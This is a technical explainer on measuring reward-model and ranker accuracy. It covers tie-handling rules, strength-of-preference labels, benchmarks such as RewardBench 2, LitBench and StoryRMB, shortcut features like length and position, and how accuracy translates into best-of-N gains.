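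The reported accuracy then depends on how the evaluator counts ties. For one Qwen model it was 20.7% with ties counted as wrong, 39.2% with ties broken at random, and 62.0% with tied questions left out. GPT-5 had almost the same accuracy by the first two methods, but only 41.7% by the third. Leaving out ties favors a ranker that produces ties on hard questions. The same choice can reorder a leaderboard. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for video, one model moved from seventh place to second when the evaluators stopped counting ties as wrong.

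Random tie-breaking is usually the fairest method for best-of-N, since the system has to show one of the tied continuations. *IRPM* (2026) gives half credit for a tied pair, which is the expected accuracy of a coin toss. Its rankers gave both texts the same score in 8.2% of pairs, and averaging eight ratings for each text reduced this to 0.47%.

Ties in people's judgments need a different rule, because a ranker should get credit for recognising them. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed one for automatic scores of translation quality. In their data, professional translators gave 42–53% of pairs tied scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Their accuracy is

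$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the people and the automatic score put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_h$ counts pairs tied only for the people, $T_m$ pairs tied only for the automatic score, and $T_{hm}$ pairs tied for both.

For example, suppose people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which makes 15 pairs, six of them tied. Automatic scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 are wrong only about the order of the last two translations, so their accuracy is 93%. Automatic scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rank the four equal translations as if they differed, so their accuracy is 60%. Several older measures ignore pairs that people consider tied, and under those measures this second set of scores is perfect.

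Scalar rankers would do badly under this rule because they never predict ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, and they choose the threshold that maximises the accuracy. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead chooses the threshold that makes the model's tie rate match the human one. If either method chose a threshold of 0.05 on the raw scores, the top two lines in the alley example would tie, and the ranker would no longer be penalised for choosing the wrong one.

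### Labels for the strength of a preference

Annotators can also record how much better one text is than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained rankers on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better", in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Their model divides the difference between two scores into zones and learns the boundaries from the data. If $d$ is the difference and the middle zone runs from $-\zeta$ to $\zeta$, the probability that an annotator answers "about equal" is

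$$P(\text{about equal}) = \sigma(\zeta - d) - \sigma(-\zeta - d)$$

With $\zeta = 1$, 46% of annotators would call the top two lines in the alley example "about equal", as their raw scores differ by 0.02. Only 6% would say the same of the top and bottom lines, whose scores differ by 3.5.

Bradley-Terry has no such zone, but statisticians have extended it to allow ties. The Rao-Kupper version from 1967 does this by shifting the Bradley-Terry curve, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. The formula of Afsharrad and colleagues becomes that version when the only labels are "better", "about equal" and "worse". Leaving out ties causes problems in training as well as testing. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for video, the standard loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while a loss that allows ties keeps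 those gaps near zero.

On 448 test comparisons, the seven-level ranker predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Random guessing among seven labels would be exactly right 14% of the time, and ordinary rankers whose boundaries were fitted after training reached at most 16.1%. The validation figures were higher, at about 55% and 85%, but the test figures are a safer guide to new comparisons.

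The seven-level ranker also made 35% fewer errors than a Bradley-Terry ranker on a general benchmark, and the average score gap in its errors was 87% smaller. The two rankers' scores may not be on the same scale, though, so the smaller gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

Strength labels can help distinguish indifference from divided taste. If two readers both answer "about equal", they are indifferent, but if one answers "significantly better" and the other "significantly worse", they have opposite tastes. A developer has to keep the individual answers, because averaging them would hide the difference.

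### Many right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward-model benchmark, deliberately includes ties. In most of the benchmark, a ranker must find the one good answer among four, but the Ties subset has 102 prompts with many good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones:

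$$\min_{\text{right}} s - \max_{\text{wrong}} s \;>\; \max_{\text{right}} s - \min_{\text{right}} s$$

Suppose a ranker gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "blue" 2.2 and the wrong answer "beige" 1.0. The gap is 1.2 and the spread is 0.8, so the ranker meets both conditions. If it gave "red" 4.0 instead, it would fail the second condition, because the spread among the right answers would be 1.8, larger than the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the wrong one. Rescaling all the scores doesn't affect either condition, so rankers with different scales can be compared.

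For best-of-N, a large spread in scores among right answers does little harm, because any of them is acceptable. It matters more in RLHF, where the generator would learn to give the same answer, such as "red", every time.

The model with the highest overall score in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork ranker, scored 81.2 on Ties, where the best score was 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Rankers built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both.

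*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "oversensitivity" for the tendency to score equally good answers differently. It separately measures how well a ranker treats equally good answers as equal and how well it distinguishes better answers from worse ones. Grouping nearby scores into clusters improved the average of these two measures for every reward model tested on RewardBench 2.

A reader may much prefer one acceptable story continuation to another, whereas "red" and "green" are equally good. The second condition would therefore unfairly penalize a story ranker for scoring a brilliant line above a passable one. The first condition doesn't assume that acceptable lines are equally good, and the 100 sets with acceptability labels would be enough to estimate how often the storytelling ranker scores an acceptable line above an unacceptable one.

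## What a ranker may learn instead of preference

A ranker can put acceptable lines above unacceptable ones without learning much about what people enjoy in a story. A screenshot of the workers' task, published by Nichols and colleagues, suggests how many options simple checks could rule out. In the story so far, alien drones have destroyed half of New York, and a woman called Jill is filming them on her phone. The ten options include the distractor and two ungrammatical lines, one of which is "Her phone was his sent to her home in California." Another option, "He was alone", fits nobody in the scene. In another, Jill takes out the phone she is already using.

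Someone with no preferences about stories could rule out the distractor and the two ungrammatical lines, guess among the other seven, and match the worker's choice 14% of the time. If they also checked each line against the story, they would be guessing among five and would match it 20% of the time. The ranker matched it 23.3% of the time. These figures assume that workers never chose a faulty line and that other turns had as many faulty lines, which one screenshot can't establish. Still, much of the ranker's advantage over chance could come from checks like these.

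A feature is a shortcut if changing it alone would change the ranker's score but not people's choices. Length, fluency, freedom from errors and closeness to the context can each be a shortcut or something people want, and a ranker's accuracy doesn't show which.

### The next sentence and the later ones

In the storytelling ranker's synthetic training data, the right answer is a story's next sentence, and the wrong answers come from the same story's 25th sentence onwards. This data contains at least two possible shortcuts.

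The right answer is always one of the story's first 21 sentences, so a ranker could do well without reading the story so far, by learning whether a sentence sounds like it comes from early or late in a story. Early sentences tend to introduce people and places, while late ones refer back to events and resolve the plot. The next sentence also tends to repeat names and words from the sentences just before it, so a ranker could just reward that overlap.

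Neither shortcut helps much in choosing among generated candidates. The generator writes all ten for the same point in the story, so whether a line seems early or late hardly separates them. Rewarding overlap would favour lines like "The bus was a bus that had broken down, and the bus was down."

The early-or-late shortcut probably didn't inflate the 23.3%, because the developers measured that figure on workers' choices among generated lines. It more likely made the ranker less accurate, by using up training on a distinction that didn't matter. The paper gives no accuracy for a ranker trained on the human choices alone, so we can't tell whether the synthetic data helped.

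### Story endings judged without the story

The Story Cloze Test, an older test, had a similar problem. A system is given the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and must choose the right ending. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the test, assumed that any model that did well had "some level of deeper story understanding".

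A year later, Roy Schwartz and colleagues showed in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) that this was wrong. Their classifier labelled each ending "right" or "wrong" from its style alone, without seeing the first four sentences, and still beat the 50% chance level by a wide margin. This is probably because people write differently when asked for a wrong ending.

A ranker can also learn something other than preference when the chosen and rejected texts come from different processes. In many of the story pairs that Xia and colleagues assembled, a language model had rewritten part of the rejected story, so a ranker could score well by recognising machine prose. That ability would not help it choose among candidates that were all written by a machine.

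### Reddit votes in LitBench

LitBench, Fein and colleagues' benchmark of Reddit stories, avoids that problem because people wrote both stories in each pair for the same prompt. But the label comes from upvotes, which depend on more than the writing. For instance, a story posted early has more time to collect votes. A difference of one or two votes also means little.

The team kept only stories with at least ten upvotes and between 50 words and 2,048 tokens. They dropped pairs in which the vote counts differed by less than 25%, and kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later, so that extra time couldn't explain its lead. In 65.25% of the remaining pairs, the story with more votes was also longer. They therefore discarded pairs until the story with more votes was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. This left 2,480 test pairs, from 2023 onwards,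 and 43,827 older training pairs.

Balancing changes what a given accuracy means. A ranker that always picks the longer story would score about 65% on the unbalanced pairs and 50% on the balanced ones. Now take a ranker that is right on 90% of the pairs in which the chosen story is longer and on 50% of the others. It would score

$$0.6525 \times 0.90 + 0.3475 \times 0.50 \approx 0.76$$

before balancing and 0.70 after. Balancing the test set therefore lowers the score of a ranker that relies on length, but doesn't reduce it to chance if the ranker has learned something else as well.

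Fein and colleagues tested the filters by training one-billion-parameter rankers on larger, less filtered sets. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 65%, despite 395,000 training pairs. With that rule but no length balancing, it levelled off at 70% with 1.03 million pairs, and the ranker usually picked the longer story. The fully filtered set gave better results with far fewer pairs.

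The rule about posting times may have introduced a new shortcut, because the chosen story is now always the later one. Later stories may have taken longer to write. If so, a ranker could learn to recognize signs of the extra time, and the test set wouldn't reveal this because it follows the same rule.

| Ranker or judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Best trained rankers, scalar and generative | 78% |
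| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained for the task | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Linear model on interpretable features | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The trained rankers had seen tens of thousands of examples of what one forum rewards, so part of their five-point lead over Claude may come from knowledge of the forum. In some of the prompts it tried, the team asked the untrained judges to predict Reddit votes, but that instruction is a poor substitute for examples.

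Fein and colleagues checked what the votes reflect with a linear model that uses features people can interpret. The most influential features include introspection, emotional resonance, stories about storytelling, and shifts in tone. The team takes this as evidence that the labels capture aspects of writing quality, and it does suggest that the votes don't just reflect popularity. But the linear model's 61.2% accuracy is only about 40% of the way from chance to the trained rankers' 78%, so most of what those rankers use remains unidentified. Some of the features could also reflect tastes particular to Reddit's users. The 2025 preprint cites reports that these users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

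Later scores on LitBench are lower. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available reward models, which scored between 57% and 70%. The model with the best average over seven benchmarks scored only 63% on LitBench. Their own rankers, trained on a mixture that included LitBench's training pairs, reached 66% and 70%. Being good at judging assistants' answers evidently doesn't make a ranker much better at predicting what Reddit readers vote for.

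### The best and worst of 64 generated stories

Fein and colleagues also tested their scalar ranker on new stories and new readers. For each of 40 prompts, they used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories, then paired the stories the ranker scored highest and lowest. They recruited 46 online workers in the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 of them compared each pair.

In the preprint, the workers chose the story the ranker placed higher 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. In the version published in March 2026, these figures are 56.4% and 43.6% instead. Both versions present the result as support for the ranker.

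This result is weak support. If the ranker's scores for 64 stories follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, roughly four times the average distance between two random stories. Pairs this far apart should have been the easiest for the ranker, yet its accuracy was about 22 points lower than on Reddit pairs. The result is also uncertain, because the roughly 460 judgments covered only 40 pairs. If judgments of the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 50% to 63%, so the ranker may have done no better than chance.

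The drop doesn't prove that the ranker had learned shortcuts, because the readers, the writers and the way of choosing pairs all changed at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 73% to chance on the same test, which suggests that these stories were hard for any judge to rank, perhaps because the workers disagreed with each other. Each pair had at least ten votes, so the team could calculate how often the workers agreed and, from that, the highest accuracy any judge could reach.

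### Pairs meant to exclude errors and length

*Beyond Correctness* takes a more direct approach with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts that are supposed to differ only in qualities such as creativity, style and emotional effect. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for confounding factors such as large differences in length.

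The team concludes from the scalar rankers' 52.7% average on these pairs that standard preference training mainly teaches rankers to detect objective errors. That would make such rankers poorly suited to choosing among competent drafts, but the evidence for this conclusion has several weaknesses.

The pairs aren't closely matched for length. In English, the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. The paper doesn't report how well a rule that picks the longer text would do. The rejected texts also have faults. Under the annotators' guide, a text scores 1 if it has awkward wording, follows a rigid template or is in the wrong language, and the rejected English texts average 1.6.

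The scalar results are also uncertain, because the English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-27B match even in their averages and standard deviations, apparently through a copying error. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints the Skywork row, so the error, if it is one, has already spread. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the scalar rankers' English average only from 52.3% to 54.2%.

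AceMath was built to judge mathematics, so its failure on poems and scripts is weak evidence about rankers trained on general preferences. RM-Mistral-7B, another of the four, scored 62.6% in English, nearly nine standard errors above chance for 1,200 pairs. That result doesn't fit the paper's description of scalar rankers as statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The paper also heavily emphasizes sharp drops in accuracy in particular genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Most scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh, so 18.2% is probably two right answers out of eleven.

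The best generative ranker's 81.8% in English is hard to interpret too. Another generative ranker of the same size and family, but built on a different base model, scored 56.8%. Both write out reasons, so doing that can't fully explain the higher score. *RMGAP* suggests that generative rankers did worse on its writing tasks because long responses vary more in formatting and phrasing, which may draw the rankers away from the style a reader asked for.

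In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models as judges on 263 of the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that picks the first text both times is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. This lets us work out each judge's accuracy on the other pairs, assuming it never declared a tie.

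| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs on which it chose the same position twice | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Position is a shortcut that has nothing to do with the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 have almost the same accuracy, but DeepSeek's verdict depended on the order in most pairs. In the rest, only about 100 pairs, it was right about 72% of the time. Giving the judges a scoring guide barely changed most of their accuracies, though GPT-5.2's rose to 57.2%.

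None of these judges came near 81.8%. The later results support the finding that this benchmark is hard, but they don't show that rankers fail on it because they had been relying on errors. A direct test would compare the same rankers on two sets of pairs from the same source, one with errors and one without. The 15% of texts that the filter removed would have been suitable for this test.

### When the simple feature is what people want

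Readers may actually prefer fluent or longer text. The storytelling workers had to pick the best continuation based on "naturalness, coherence, and interestingness". A ranker that rejects ungrammatical lines and lines that contradict the story covers much of the first two criteria, so it has learned some of the workers' actual preferences, though not all of them.

It is less clear that length is only a bias. A longer story has room for a developed character or a second twist, and Reddit's readers may have voted for those. If so, the 65.25% figure partly reflects taste, and balancing the pairs removes some real preference as well as bias. A ranker trained on the balanced pairs might undervalue the longer stories that those readers like. Balancing is still reasonable, because a ranker can learn about plot and character directly, and one that relies on length will also rank padded stories higher.

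The preference for longer text also depends on the task. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often the chosen reply was the longer one in six preference datasets. It was longer 56% to 59% of the time in the three datasets about helpfulness, but 34% to 43% of the time in the three about avoiding harm, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safer reply. People evidently don't want length for its own sake. A ranker that had learned to favor longer replies from the helpfulness datasets would score below chance on the others.

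The same feature can be a good guide to preferences in one setting and a shortcut in another. To find out which, researchers have to change something and see whether the ranker and the readers respond the same way.

### Matched pairs

The most direct method is to edit a text. A researcher could take one of the storytelling system's continuations, add ten empty words, and have the ranker score both versions and new readers choose between them. If the longer version scores higher but readers prefer the original, the ranker is using length as a shortcut; if readers also prefer the longer version, it isn't. Correcting a grammatical mistake would test fluency in the same way. The edit has to change only the feature being tested, which is easy for a spelling mistake and hard for something like emotional depth.

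Developers can sort existing test cases by the feature without recruiting new readers. For pairs, they would report accuracy separately for cases where the chosen text was longer and where it was shorter. In the earlier example those figures were 90% and 50%, and the gap shows a reliance on length that isn't visible in the overall 70%. For the storytelling ranker, they could compare how often it found the worker's choice when that was one of the longest lines and when it was one of the shortest. A gap alone doesn't prove that the ranker is at fault, because workers may have chosen short lines for less predictable reasons.

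### Hiding the context

If a ranker predicts choices just as well without the story, it isn't using the story. Developers can test this by removing the story from the finished ranker's input. This is quick, but the ranker may behave erratically on a kind of input that wasn't in its training data. Alternatively, they can train a second ranker on the continuations alone, as Schwartz and colleagues did with endings, and compare its accuracy with that of the original.

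Suppose a storytelling ranker trained without the stories scored 20%. The story would account for only about 3 of the original's 13 points above chance. Shortcuts might explain some of the remaining 10 points, but not all, since some lines are better written than others whatever comes before them. Still, the developers could no longer cite the 23.3% as evidence that the ranker follows a plot.

Generative rankers write out their reasons, which can also be checked. With only two possible verdicts, a ranker can easily be right for a bad reason. Li and colleagues measured how often this happened by using GPT-5.5 to compare rankers' reasons with people's written critiques of the same replies. For one version of their ranker, whose training reward didn't depend on the quality of its reasons, 25.8% of the correct verdicts came with unreliable reasons. Rewarding good reasons as well reduced this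 to 17.1%. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because the stated reasons may differ from what produced the verdict.

### New annotators

A ranker can also learn the habits of the people who labelled its training data. Nichols and colleagues assigned stories to the training and test sets at random, so a worker who wrote several stories could appear in both. If a few prolific workers liked jokes, the ranker could learn to pick jokes and do well on the test without predicting anyone else's choices. Keeping all of a worker's stories in the same set would prevent this, and would need no new data if the developers still have the workers' identifiers.

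Testing a ranker on new people requires enough choices from each person. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on chatbots' answers. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of the chatbots to each person's votes. The average correlation between these rankings and the one fitted to everyone's votes was only 0.04, and for 57% of the voters it was near zero or negative. With Elo, a different rating method, the average correlation was 0.43. A result that changes this much with the method probably reflects noise as well as real disagreement. It is still a reason to report a ranker's accuracy for each person, because a ranker can have good average accuracy and do no better than guessing for many people.

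### New domains

Le and colleagues trained rankers on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama ranker on three helpfulness datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
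| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The ranker trained on HelpSteer3 falls from 79.3% to 61.0% when tested on Anthropic Helpful. This drop overstates the loss from training on a different dataset, because even a ranker trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. It is fairer to compare rankers within a column of the table, on the same test set. Here that gives a loss of 11.7 points, about half of the gain over chance made by the ranker trained on Anthropic Helpful. The other losses in the table are between 4 and 12 points. The average across all six datasets and two model families was 5.2 points.

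Most of what these rankers learned about helpfulness therefore carried over, but a substantial part applied only to the dataset they were trained on. Some of that part may reflect real differences in what the judges wanted rather than shortcuts, because the datasets differ in their prompts and reply style, and GPT-4 rather than people judged the UltraFeedback replies. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

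Training may pull a model's internal representations towards features of one dataset. Penalising that movement had mixed results in rankers trained on a smaller model's labels. For a Llama ranker trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. For a Qwen ranker with the same two datasets, it lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points.

The most useful new domain for the storytelling ranker would be lines from another generator. All the lines its workers chose or rejected came from versions of the same GPT-2 system, which often made mistakes like those in Jill's story. Current language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so a ranker that had learned mainly to detect grammatical errors would do little better than chance on their candidates.

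## Whether higher accuracy brings better picks

Best-of-N is meant to give the user better text, which accuracy doesn't measure directly. A ranker that always picked the annotator's second choice would have a top-1 accuracy of zero but still improve almost every story. To turn accuracy into an expected improvement, we need an assumption about how a ranker's scores relate to quality.

### From accuracy to gain

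Let a candidate's quality be how much the annotator likes it at the moment of choosing. Measure quality and score in standard deviations from the generator's average, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A candidate with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $rs$. Best-of-N picks the highest score, so the expected gain in quality over a random candidate is

$$\text{gain} = r \, m_N$$

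where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal variables. It is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.04 for thirty.

Accuracy depends on the same correlation. For two random candidates, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation $r$, and the probability that both differences have the same sign is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Accuracy on random pairs | Gain with 10 candidates | Gain with 30 candidates |
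|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.37 | 62% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.04 |

In this model, the gain always rises with accuracy, but each further point adds less. One point of accuracy adds about three times as much gain near 50% as near 90%. Extra candidates can also make up for a weaker ranker. Going from ten candidates to thirty raises the gain by a third, about as much as improving the ranker's accuracy from 62% to 66%.

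The row for 0.37 describes the storytelling ranker. Its 23.3% accuracy among ten options implied that the worker's favourite scored about 0.63 standard deviations higher than the others on average. In this model, the favourite of ten has an expected quality of 1.54, and the other nine average −0.17 because all ten average zero. The gap in quality is therefore 1.71, and the expected gap in score is $r$ times that, so $r = 0.63/1.71 \approx 0.37$. The implied accuracy of 62% is lower than the earlier estimate for pairs because that estimate compared the worker's favourite with a random alternative, which is easier than comparing two random lines.

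The expected gain is 0.57 standard deviations, or 0.51 if only the nine real options count. A worker would prefer the ranker's pick to a random line from the generator about 66% of the time. With the best possible ranker, that rate would be 91%.

This gain is measured on the worker's noisy preference, which includes passing moods and plans for the plot that no ranker could know. The noise averages out over many picks, so the whole gain is in the predictable part, and noisy labels make a ranker look less useful than it is. If half of the variance in workers' preferences were noise, the predictable part would have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the ranker would improve it by $0.57/0.71 \approx 0.8$ of its standard deviations.

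The acceptability judgments are a useful check because different workers made them. If 39.8% of the generator's lines are acceptable, the threshold for acceptability is 0.26 standard deviations above average. A ranker with $r = 0.37$ choosing among ten lines should then pick an acceptable one about 63% of the time, and the real ranker did so 62% of the time. The 62% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the match could easily have been less close.

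Only the order of the scores matters, so the normal model doesn't need them to be normally distributed. We can stretch any set of scores into a normal distribution without changing any picks. But the model also assumes that expected quality keeps rising at the same rate up to the highest scores. This may not hold for real rankers, because their training data contained few extremely high-scoring texts and there is a limit to how good one sentence can be. The correlation also changes with the texts and readers. LitBench's ranker had 78% accuracy on Reddit pairs, which would imply a correlation of 0.77. But readers preferred the generated stories it scored highest to those it scored lowest only 57% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.05.

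### More candidates in the storytelling system

In later work on the storytelling system, Nichols and colleagues varied the number of candidates and measured how often the ranker's pick was acceptable. The share rose fastest up to about ten candidates and more slowly after that. Because the system was meant for a robot that tells stories aloud, they also measured how long players would have to wait, and they settled on thirty candidates.

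The normal model predicts a curve of this shape. With $r = 0.37$, the acceptable share should rise from 40% with one candidate to 57% with five, 63% with ten and 70% with thirty. But other models that fit the result for ten candidates predict very different shares for thirty.

Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, studied how quickly the rate of unacceptable outputs falls as the number of candidates grows. One of their models, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, assumes that the ranker picks the second-best candidate a fixed fraction as often as the best, the third-best that same fraction as often as the second, and so on. If each candidate has probability $\epsilon$ of being unacceptable and the fraction is $q$, the rate of unacceptable picks is

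$$P_{\text{err}} = \frac{[q(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon]^N - q^N}{1-q^N}$$

This falls exponentially towards zero. With $\epsilon = 0.602$, a fraction of 0.81 reproduces the storytelling result for ten candidates. With the same values, the model predicts that more than 90% of picks from thirty would be acceptable. That seems far too high, because in the model the ranker finds the best line almost as often among thirty candidates as among ten.

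Farinhas and colleagues also describe a ranker that is better than random but never eliminates errors. Its probability of picking a candidate falls linearly from the best to the worst, and its error rate levels off at $\epsilon^2$ as N grows. For the storytelling generator, such a ranker would pick an acceptable line 59% of the time from ten candidates, 62% from thirty, and never more than 64%. All three models are consistent with the measured 62% for ten candidates, so developers need to measure the effect of a larger N rather than infer it from the accuracy at one N.

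Measuring it doesn't require new judgments for every N. Suppose people have judged a pool of $n$ candidates for the same context, and let $q_{(i)}$ be the quality of the candidate in position $i$ of the ranker's order. The average result of best-of-$k$ over all possible subsets of the pool is

$$\hat{q}_k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \binom{n-i}{k-1} \, q_{(i)}$$

The candidate in position $i$ is picked when the subset contains it and the other $k-1$ members come from the $n-i$ candidates below it. If $q$ is 1 for a correct or acceptable output and 0 otherwise, the formula estimates best-of-$k$ accuracy or acceptability without bias. With nine judged lines and $k = 3$, the ranker's top line gets a weight of 33%, the second 25% and the third 18%, while the last two get none. The storytelling developers could have used their 100 sets of judged lines to estimate acceptability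 for every $k$ from one to nine. However, all the estimates would use the same pool, so an unrepresentative pool would distort all of them.

Acceptability measures single lines, but a player experiences a whole story. To test whole stories, Nichols and colleagues had the system write both sides of the story, with and without the ranker, and asked workers to compare the results. They collected 100 comparisons per question, and the ranked version won on every question, including which storyteller sounded more human, which was more interesting and which story people liked better. Both versions used the same language model, so the test isolates the ranker's contribution.

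In another test, people wrote stories with either the thirty-candidate system or a plain GPT-2. Crowdworkers and 22 university students both preferred the thirty-candidate system on every question, in most cases by a statistically significant margin. This comparison is closer to real use, but it is weaker evidence about the ranker because the plain GPT-2 lacked both the ranker and the training on stories.

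### Benchmark scores and best-of-16

The storytelling evidence involves a single ranker, so it can't show whether more accurate rankers make better picks. Malik and colleagues tested this with RewardBench 2 by comparing 113 reward models on the same candidates. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and general chat. Each reward model chose one answer per question, and the team scored the choices as if they were the language model's only answers.

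The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results in this selection task. The benchmark's factuality section predicted the results best, and its mathematics section was especially good at predicting results on mathematics and code.

This is good evidence that accuracy matters for best-of-N, with two limits. First, the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark might be a much weaker guide among ten strong models. Second, six of the seven tests have answers that a program can check. The benchmark's sections on staying on topic and on ties were less closely related to the results, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven tests not covering those skills.

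### StoryRMB and StoryReward

A good score on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee good judgment of stories. Xia and colleagues built StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 cases in which a ranker has to find the chosen story among four, so guessing scores 25%. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores 32.7% on StoryRMB, but 75.3 on RewardBench 2, which also mostly uses sets of four.

| Ranker | Accuracy on StoryRMB |
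|---|---|
| StoryReward, built on Qwen3-8B | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 as a judge | 62.4% |
| StoryReward, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B without story training | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM, the best existing reward model | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without story training | 24.3% |
| WQRM, a reward model for writing | 24.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 18.7% |
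| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 14.9% |

The 24% scores are indistinguishable from guessing, but QRM's is about eight standard errors below chance. A ranker that far below chance has a consistent preference that runs against the labels. This may be partly because existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories. They did much worse when a person wrote the chosen story and language models wrote the rejected ones.

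Training the two StoryReward models on the roughly 100,000 story pairs described earlier raised accuracy by 21 points for the Qwen version and 37 for the Llama version. The Qwen version was then more accurate than every larger model in the comparison.

Language models helped set the labels, which makes these accuracies harder to interpret. Four models (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) scored the machine-written stories. When their rankings agreed well enough, a majority vote decided the order and people then verified it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. People may accept a ranking they wouldn't have produced, so the benchmark probably favours rankers that tend to agree with language models. That could be one reason GPT-4o did so much better than most of the reward models.

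StoryReward's training data also resemble the benchmark. A language model chose the winner in more than half of the training pairs, and in most of the rest the winner is a human story and the loser is a machine's rewrite. A ranker could learn both patterns and score well on StoryRMB without predicting readers' preferences equally well.

The best-of-N test avoids most of this problem because people supplied the whole ranking. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Xia and colleagues then had pairs of rankers each pick one of the same 16 stories and checked which pick people had ranked higher. StoryReward's pick ranked lower in fewer than 30% of cases against each of the other reward models. Some of the remaining cases were ties, where both rankers picked the same story.

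The ranker with higher accuracy made better picks. The size of the improvement is unclear, because it was compared with other rankers, and several of those may be no better than random choice. The average human rank of StoryReward's picks would be more informative. It would be 8.5 for random picks and 1 for perfect ones, and the team already has the data to calculate it.

### Why accuracy is not enough for training

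If a better ranker makes better picks, it also seems likely to train better models through reinforcement learning. In an early paper on aligning chatbots, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) predicted that the results of reinforcement learning would improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities".

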